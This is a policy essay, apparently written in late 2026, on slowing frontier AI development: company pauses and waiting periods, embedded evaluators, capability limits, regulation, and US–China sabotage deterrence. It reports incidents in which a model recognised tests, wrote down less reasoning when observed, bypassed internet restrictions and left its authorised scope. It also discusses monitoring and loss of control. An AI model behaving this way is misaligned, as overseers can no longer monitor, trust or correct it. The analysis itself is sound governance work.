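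OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for about two weeks in August. By its own account in *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It then released GPT-6 Astra in September, despite unresolved doubts. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe.

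*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, turned pacing AI progress into a public debate. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the year's incidents would have been catastrophic with more capable systems. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that those governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he believed an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

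Leaders of rival companies supported the proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators as well, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* also quotes support from Elon Musk and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Governments were less receptive, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

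OpenAI paused again in late September after another incident, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* adds that the company stopped running them with tools. On September 28 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

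The September pause had almost certainly ended by late November. OpenAI's November 30 essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, refers to it as a past event without saying when it ended. By then the company had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it could hardly have tested and offered to customers without evaluating the model or running it with tools. It is harder to tell from outside whether OpenAI had the extra safeguards it wanted before restarting. Some of the work on them is known. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, the company stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security.

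Meanwhile, companies kept racing to release new models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and November 18, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

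On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published theirs a few hours later. Both companies now asked for limits on all developers, but they proposed very different ones.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the company had raised the standard of security and alignment it requires before training a new generation, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

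According to Mathur, the company first moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using major new algorithms in training, it assesses whether they would make a model less safe or harder to monitor. These changes may matter more than the six-week delay, because a delay does little for safety if everyone spends it preparing a larger training run.

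UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the time lost to the delay. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how anyone could check the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay on October 26, listing it as a business risk in the papers for its share sale. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. But before rivals risk a delay of their own, they need somebody they trust to confirm the dates, which evaluators inside the company might be able to do.

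### What a waiting period would change

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, but alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions and an agency that could extend the wait. He compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

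The wait would slow research by less than its length suggests, because the company can keep using its previous model. Let *w* be the length of the wait in days, and let *g* be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. During the wait, the company does as much research as the new model would have allowed in *w*/*g* days. The wait therefore delays the next model by

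*w* − *w*/*g* = *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days.

| Research pace with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A two-week wait hardly slows research if each model is only slightly better at it than the last. The wait slows research more when a new model is a big jump, which is also when people most need time to study it. Fourteen days is too short to control the pace of frontier development by itself, as critics say. But it could still give researchers time to begin examining a model before it starts writing its successor's code, and give the company practice at enforcing the rule on its own staff.

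The proposed law would need careful definitions, because the wait starts when training ends, and training might never clearly end. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps training Agent-2 continuously on new data. A company could also release ten small updates, none of which counts as advancing the frontier. A regulator could address both problems by starting the wait whenever a system's measured ability rises by a fixed amount, however the company achieved the increase.

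The exemption for safety work is another weak point, because the company decides which projects qualify. For example, developing a better way to make models follow instructions counts as alignment research, but it also makes the models more useful for building their successors. Outside reviewers could check a sample of the exempt projects.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most of these proposals depend on someone being able to see what a company is doing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the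 design of the models.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish. Evaluators with an intermediate level of access will be able to publish freely but will see less than METR does.

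These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. But the companies still choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic itself says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. If a public body assigned evaluators to companies, the evaluators would also not need to please a company to be invited back.

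Staff numbers are a problem too. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors work permanently inside the largest banks, but those supervisors work in large teams with decades of practice. Six people couldn't vouch for everything the company does, but they could still answer a narrow question, such as whether anyone used a new model for capabilities research during its 14-day wait.

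*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, criticizes companies for not giving evaluators the full access they promised because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Model designs are among the things they exclude. A new design may make a model's reasoning impossible to read, so an evaluator who can't look at the design may miss an important change.

### OpenAI's movable limit

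OpenAI wants to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they can no longer understand its decisions well enough to challenge them. The limit would rise as safety methods improve and, Altman added, as people's abilities grow.

A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can see and understand what a model is doing. This focus fits the problem with Astra, which wrote down less of its reasoning when it had evidence that somebody was reading. It would also give companies a reason to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, even if those designs perform better.

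NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its results over time. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently. A low score also doesn't measure how far a model has surpassed people at planning or persuasion, so it can't by itself show when the limit has been reached.

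The larger gap is enforcement. UA.News points out that OpenAI does not say what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, whereas Amodei names agencies, licensed auditors and a power to block models. OpenAI does say it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. Without an agreed test for losing control, each company would decide for itself whether it was keeping that promise.

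Amodei's wait and OpenAI's limit could work together, because the wait slows development at any level of capability and the limit restricts capability even when development is slow. A country that adopted only the wait could delay systems nobody understands by a few months and still end up with them.

### Agreements between companies

Rodriguez points out that no company wants to slow down first, because each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made its own pledge similarly conditional in February 2026.

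Two companies could stop racing each other by merging. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, having fewer teams usually makes a race safer. But if two of three equal companies merged, the third would face a rival with twice its resources and might cut more corners to survive. A merger of all three would end the American race, but it would also create a single, very powerful developer, which would make a coup easier. If the companies instead held minority stakes in each other, as in the plan for Magma, they would race less intensely without one chief executive controlling them all.

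In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises that if a value-aligned and safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The idea is attractive because the company that drops out would add its staff and computing power to the other's safety work. However, OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, and the promise was easier to make before the company had investors expecting it to win. If the leading companies are about even, each can also claim that the other isn't ahead. The promise would be more useful if several companies made it and let an outside panel decide when it applied.

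Adopting shared standards is a smaller step for a company. According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the risks are acceptable, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hopes other companies will do the same. He thinks earlier safety frameworks didn't adequately cover what happens while a model is still in development. If companies exchanged these safety cases, each would have less reason to assume the worst about the others. OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

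Good practices can also spread without an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" that works partly through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This may work well for practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice, but it is unlikely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress. thezvi objects that Anthropic also draws others into a race to build superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second place.

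Antitrust law limits how far companies can coordinate. A company may generally slow down on its own, publish its safety cases and share alignment research. An agreement among competitors not to train or sell a better product until a certain date looks much more like a cartel. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, while Altman says companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. Both are probably right, since they mean different steps. A narrow exemption could allow agreements on safety standards and waiting periods, require companies to publish those agreements, and expire after a year or two unless lawmakers renewed it. It should not cover agreements about prices or customers.

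### What the law already requires

The European Union has the strongest rules in force. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, test the models against attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or recall it if necessary, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. These powers mainly cover models that companies offer in Europe, so they have much less effect on a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

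California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Neither state can order a company to stop training. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company like Anthropic that has just raised $81.3 billion from investors.

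At the federal level, companies have made promises that Congress has not made binding. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It may help a little, because each company can point to the public promise if a rival breaks it. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

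| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop a company from training a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Not directly; it can restrict a model's sale in Europe |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | Yes, if the risks are unacceptable |
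| Casar and Sanders's ban on superintelligence | Bill | Yes, for systems too powerful to control |

Amodei's five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. To pace the frontier, the law could cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or forbid them to train or use models beyond certain thresholds without matching safeguards. He prefers the thresholds and would let an agency set them. Thresholds allow fast progress when safety is also advancing fast. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap on it becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

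He also wants federal law to be a floor, so states could go further in most areas. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Congress has long argued over whether to override state AI laws. A company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Any list of required tests will leave something out, and liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that aren't on the list.

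Risk reports could easily become a formality. thezvi expects that a company could satisfy a reporting rule without revealing much, and points to the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for legal compliance. Regulators could discourage uninformative reports by asking embedded evaluators whether a company's report matches the documents its staff actually use.

### What researchers can contribute

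According to Business Standard, there is no common method for judging whether a model can safely help train its successor. Researchers could make the biggest difference here, because both the waiting period and OpenAI's thresholds depend on somebody eventually making that judgement. They could, for example, plant known faults in training code, ask a model to improve the code, and see whether it reports the faults, ignores them or makes them worse. The tests would have to closely resemble ordinary work, since a model that recognises a test half the time may behave well only when it does.

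They could also measure how much each new model speeds up research. A company could give similar projects to teams using the old and new models and compare how long the teams take. The result is the *g* in the calculation above, and it would help regulators decide how long to make the wait. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommends that developers track the pace of software progress as an early warning that AI is accelerating its own development.

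OpenAI's limit requires a measure of perplexity that is comparable across companies. An independent group could keep a secret collection of newly written text and run every developer's best models on it. Because different models split text into pieces of different sizes, the group would have to compare prediction errors per character instead of per piece. Companies would also have to submit their unreleased models, or the results would leave out the systems that matter most.

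### Objections to pacing

Some critics say that regulating AI would protect the largest developers from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large developers can afford many lawyers and would write the rules to keep others out. As early as 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, which would explain why their leaders ask for it.

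The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture tends to happen slowly and out of sight, while this debate is public and most people are wary of AI companies. That is only partly reassuring, because a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public only when somebody leaked it in October. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the parts on whether federal rules would override state laws. The objection also applies more to some rules than to others. Expensive audits burden small companies most, but a 60-day wait sets the leader back at least as much as a newcomer. Lawmakers could exempt companies far from the frontier and pay for the audits of those just approaching it.

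**The power of the regulator.** Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is a serious worry when the leading companies are almost level, because an agency could decide the race by extending one company's wait by 90 days and not its rival's. An official could use that power to extract a favour, or a president could use it against a chief executive they disliked. Congress could reduce the danger by setting the same basic wait for everyone, requiring the agency to publish its reasons for any extension, and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. Without a regulator, company executives would still hold this kind of power.

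**Losing ground to China.** Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. Amodei estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months at most, so if every American company matched Anthropic's six weeks, they would lose between 12% and 23% of that lead. A legally required wait would reduce the lead with each new model. If American developers built four frontier models in a year, each making research 1.2 times as fast, a 90-day wait for each would set them back about 60 days in total. That is a third of a six-month lead, a significant loss but not an obviously unreasonable one.

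Amodei would protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and making it harder to steal models or train on their outputs. These measures may gain time, but they also support the suspicion in China that pacing is a way to hold the country back. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race in which the follower speeds up while the leader pauses. In that model, the follower stops speeding up when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips doesn't have the same effect. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents could therefore matter as much as export controls, which makes the recent US–China talks somewhat important.

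Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI developers with drug companies and suggests that they keep developing new models freely but test them much more before release. This would protect customers and cost less, but a rule on release would not cover the harm that an AI agent can cause from inside the company, as the year's incidents showed. Drug companies don't have this problem because an untested drug stays in the laboratory.

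Other critics think the proposals are far too weak and too slow. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's second essay by promoting his bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Sixty more days may not help if nobody knows how to control such a system.

Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi asks how the company would find out that it was wrong, and whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The second question matters because someone who would pause if China did too has a reason to work on an agreement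 between states, while someone who would go ahead anyway is relying on alignment research to succeed in time.

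## If governments run or direct development in rivalry

Nobody can set rules for the United States and China the way a government can for companies racing inside its borders. If each government comes to see AI mainly as a source of military power, it may take control of its developers, hide their work and try to hold back the other side's. Officials would then decide what to train and when to use it, and a wrong guess about a rival could start a war.

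### From contracts to a national project

Governments can take anything from a light grip on AI development to complete control of it.

| Government's role | What it does | What could lead it to take the role |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and gatekeeper | Buys AI for its agencies and restricts exports of chips | It wants the benefits of AI and a lead over rivals |
| Supervisor | Vets staff, sets security rules, tests models and decides who may use the most dangerous ones | A foreign theft, or models that could do serious military damage |
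| Director | Tells companies what to build and makes them share computing power | Signs that a rival is about to automate AI research |
| Owner | Runs a single national project, mostly in secret | A war, or companies that refuse to cooperate |

A government could skip a step in an emergency, but going back would be harder. Once officials have classified a company's research, they can't easily let the company sell the results again.

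*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes today's light regulation as unstable because governments will want more control as AI gains military and economic importance. That seems right, but some governments may gain that control without owning AI developers. The United States, for example, buys most of its weapons from private companies that it supervises closely.

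### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for this scenario in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle such a technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes how similar ideas gained influence. In October 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A month later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

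Supporters of a single government project hope it would bring better security, more time for safety work and lawful authority. Intelligence agencies know how foreign spies work, and they can vet staff and guard buildings in ways that a company in a hurry would resist. A single project could also use part of America's lead over China to make its systems safe, whereas companies that are nearly tied with each other can't pause for long. An elected government answers to courts and a legislature, which gives it more authority than an unelected chief executive to decide who controls the most powerful weapon in the world.

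The argument about the lead is the most persuasive, but it holds only if the government uses the lead to improve safety. An administration that thinks it is in an arms race may prefer to use every month to get further ahead. None of the three benefits clearly requires public ownership. A government that only supervised companies could impose the same security rules on all of them and make them pause together.

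### The case against

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. Like Aschenbrenner, they assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive.

On those assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence, particularly if superintelligence could disable the rival's nuclear weapons. The rival might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but the case for racing assumes that they do. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would need too many chips and too much power to stay hidden. Its rivals might also hold off because they thought they could win the race, but then the United States might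 lose it.

The race would also make it harder to keep control of the technology. AI would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to keep up, and people are most likely to lose control of it when it improves that fast. If the project's leaders did keep control, they would hold enormous power at home. A project that has to be quick and secret can't consult the public, and a coup would be easiest to prepare within a single secret project.

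Whether this should persuade a government depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 7 because of these dangers, racing against a rival at 3, and holding back while the rival races at 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is *q*, restraint is better when

10*q* > 7*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or *q* > 50%.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to race, so evidence that the rival is holding back could prevent the race. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, a government would race whatever it expected its rival to do. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance would not solve. Much of the disagreement about a national project is therefore about whether winning alone would be safe. Someone who thinks alignment is easy and trusts the government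 with superintelligence will put the value of racing alone closer to 12.

MIRI's agenda rates the risks of several possible courses, including one in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful, lasting regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
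| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of a group that favours an international halt. Still, they show the trade-off in a national project, which would keep dangerous models away from terrorists but increase the risk from war and from whoever ran the project.

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant to work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to winning. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

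If the United States were about to let AI systems do all its AI research, China would be in danger whether or not the Americans kept control of them. If they kept control, they might soon have weapons that China could not resist, and China could not hold them to a promise not to use them. If they lost control, the AI system would threaten both countries. It might be too late to act once the system existed, so China would have a strong reason to stop the project beforehand. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

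The threat is credible only if the state making it is able and willing to carry it out. It is probably able to now, because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, on fragile supply chains for chips, and on companies whose security is weak against a foreign intelligence service. Its willingness is easier to believe if it can start small. It could first corrupt a training run in secret, then move on to open cyberattacks, and use missiles only if those failed. Each step would also give the other side a chance to back down.

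If both governments expect this, neither gains much by trying to dominate. Both then have a reason to slow down and to show each other that they have, because a government that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the rival is still trying to dominate.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasise that MAIM relies on prevention instead of retaliation. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can build something more stable.

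### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | States can see missiles coming | States can see large data centres, but not easily what the models inside can do |
| Red line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which developers approach gradually |
| Speed | Minutes, with the response planned in advance | Anything from days to years between automated research and superintelligence |
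| Escalation | Retaliation would devastate the attacker, so neither side starts | Sabotage could begin at a low level and grow into a war |

**Red lines and detection.** In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines don't have to be exact. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that line is. But an attack that takes down a power grid is a single, obvious event, while the share of research done by AI rises a little with each model. Even Anthropic finds it hard to judge whether its own models have crossed its threshold for AI research, and a foreign intelligence service would have far less information.

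MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out a related circular problem. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat. The paper therefore proposes earlier red lines, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are much easier to observe, but enforcing them would also delay many of AI's benefits.

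If automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think months to years is more likely, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if progress proved faster. Events in 2026 give their view some support. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which was a large change but one that a rival could notice in time to respond.

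**Escalation.** Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and the United States might guess this and ignore their threats. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race itself, and that without agreed steps states would strike earlier and with less information. This fairly answers people who blame MAIM for every risk of war over AI, but it doesn't show that states would keep to the agreed steps once an attack had killed someone.

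*Refining MAIM* gives reasons to doubt that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises simulating US–China races, sabotage has often slowed both sides, but the essay's author had not seen it halt either one.

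Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a deeper objection. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state which gives up its project loses much the same as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up. Suppose winning is worth 100 and sabotage succeeds 80% of the time. Racing then brings an average gain of 20 before counting the losses from sabotage, so the threat deters only if being sabotaged leaves the state more than 25 worse off than giving up would (0.8 × 25 = 20). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and reveals hostile intentions, and that threats could at least steer a determined rival towards less dangerous methods.

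Delay could also matter more than these critics think. Delaying the leader by six months would erase a six-month lead. If both sides delay each other equally, the gap stays the same, but safety researchers gain time.

MAIM also complicates the case for protecting model weights. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains, security has to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project. Few security teams could deliberately aim for that balance, and a state that relied on it would be exposed if its own defences fell behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if security became good enough to stop hackers and saboteurs, states would have no milder way to signal alarm than threatening missile strikes.

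### How likely sabotage is

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put rough numbers on the argument, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does, he thinks it 60% likely that Chinese sabotage will delay American development by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war:

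0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25.

The same estimates give about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. Not all of those cases would end in war, but 17% is high for a strategy meant to prevent war. The estimates also depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it has little hope of competing in AI. A balance between the United States and China would not reassure Russia if both were pulling far ahead of it.

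### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

The US government is still mostly a customer and gatekeeper. On October 4 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that he has told federal agencies to use it and ordered work on an official definition. Despite its name, the force is not a national project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not work as an AI research laboratory.

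Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Its leaders will also review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, which could lead to closer supervision. They include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and the choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a national security matter.

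Clayton's explanation was that "the risk of not being first is high", quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). A Chinese official could say the same. If both governments act on that belief, they will race even if each would have preferred restraint. Trump said on September 29 that he did not want to work with President Xi on governing AI, although officials from the two countries have held talks.

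Export controls, including the tighter rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, are the strongest measure the United States now uses against Chinese AI. They preserve the American lead without requiring the government to run AI development. But they may also make China more tempted to sabotage American projects. China might tolerate an American breakthrough if it could steal the model and catch up, but with too few chips it could not run enough copies to compete. Hendrycks and colleagues value controls mainly as a way to keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states, a use that threatens China much less.

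China's intentions are harder to judge. According to *Refining MAIM*, China clearly aims to match or overtake the United States in science and technology. But Delaney notes that doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Chinese companies also still compete with one another, and many publish their model weights, which companies in a secret national project would not do. A smaller secret programme could still exist alongside them.

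### What could lower the danger

**Governments.** The United States and China could tell each other privately which activities they would treat as a bid for dominance, and agree how to ask about a suspicious data centre before acting. They could keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Delaney suggests that the United States could also give its models rules against helping to overthrow foreign governments or letting anyone build a successor without the same restrictions. He doubts that it would accept such limits, and China would need some way to check that it had.

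Some preparations help only if a government has already chosen its strategy. A government that accepts MAIM should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people, and should not aim for perfect cybersecurity. One that intends to race should aim for perfect cybersecurity, bury or disperse its data centres, and threaten severe retaliation. A government that mixes the two strategies could provoke an attack without being able to withstand it. Delaney considers alignment research, closer monitoring of domestic developers, and research into ways to check an agreement safer choices because they are useful under either strategy.

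A government could also try to make losing the race less disastrous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces. The idea comes from the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. This approach avoids the problem of red lines, but it assumes that defences can keep up with AI, which people who believe in a decisive advantage doubt.

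**Companies asked to take part.** A company has the most bargaining power before it hands over its staff and computers. It could insist on a written legal basis for the project, regular reports to legislators of both parties, and continued access for outside evaluators with security clearance. It could also ask for a rule that the project stops if it fails agreed safety tests, whatever the rival is doing. If the government refused, the company could still accept closer supervision instead of merging into a single project. Its position would be much stronger if all the leading companies asked for the same conditions, since officials could otherwise choose the most compliant one.

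**Researchers.** MIRI's agenda includes research on how much computing power dangerous abilities require and how long a sabotaged project would take to recover. Both answers affect whether threats are credible. Sabotage is fairly easy if developers still need enormous training runs, but much harder if they can spread the work over many small sites. Researchers in the two countries could also publish independent estimates of who is ahead, because a government that overestimates its rival may race or attack without cause.

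**Middle powers.** Countries that will not build the most advanced AI could suffer from a war over it or be ruled by the winner. In March 2025, about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to work through such cases. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a "hypercompetition" between two or more controllable superintelligences, which could lead to an extremely fast war, and a "hyperpower" with only one, which could lead to global tyranny. They recommend rules for predictable, limited sabotage and retaliation, so that neither side mistakes a warning for the start of a war. If the AI powers refuse to cooperate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to lay the foundations of agreements that those powers could join later.

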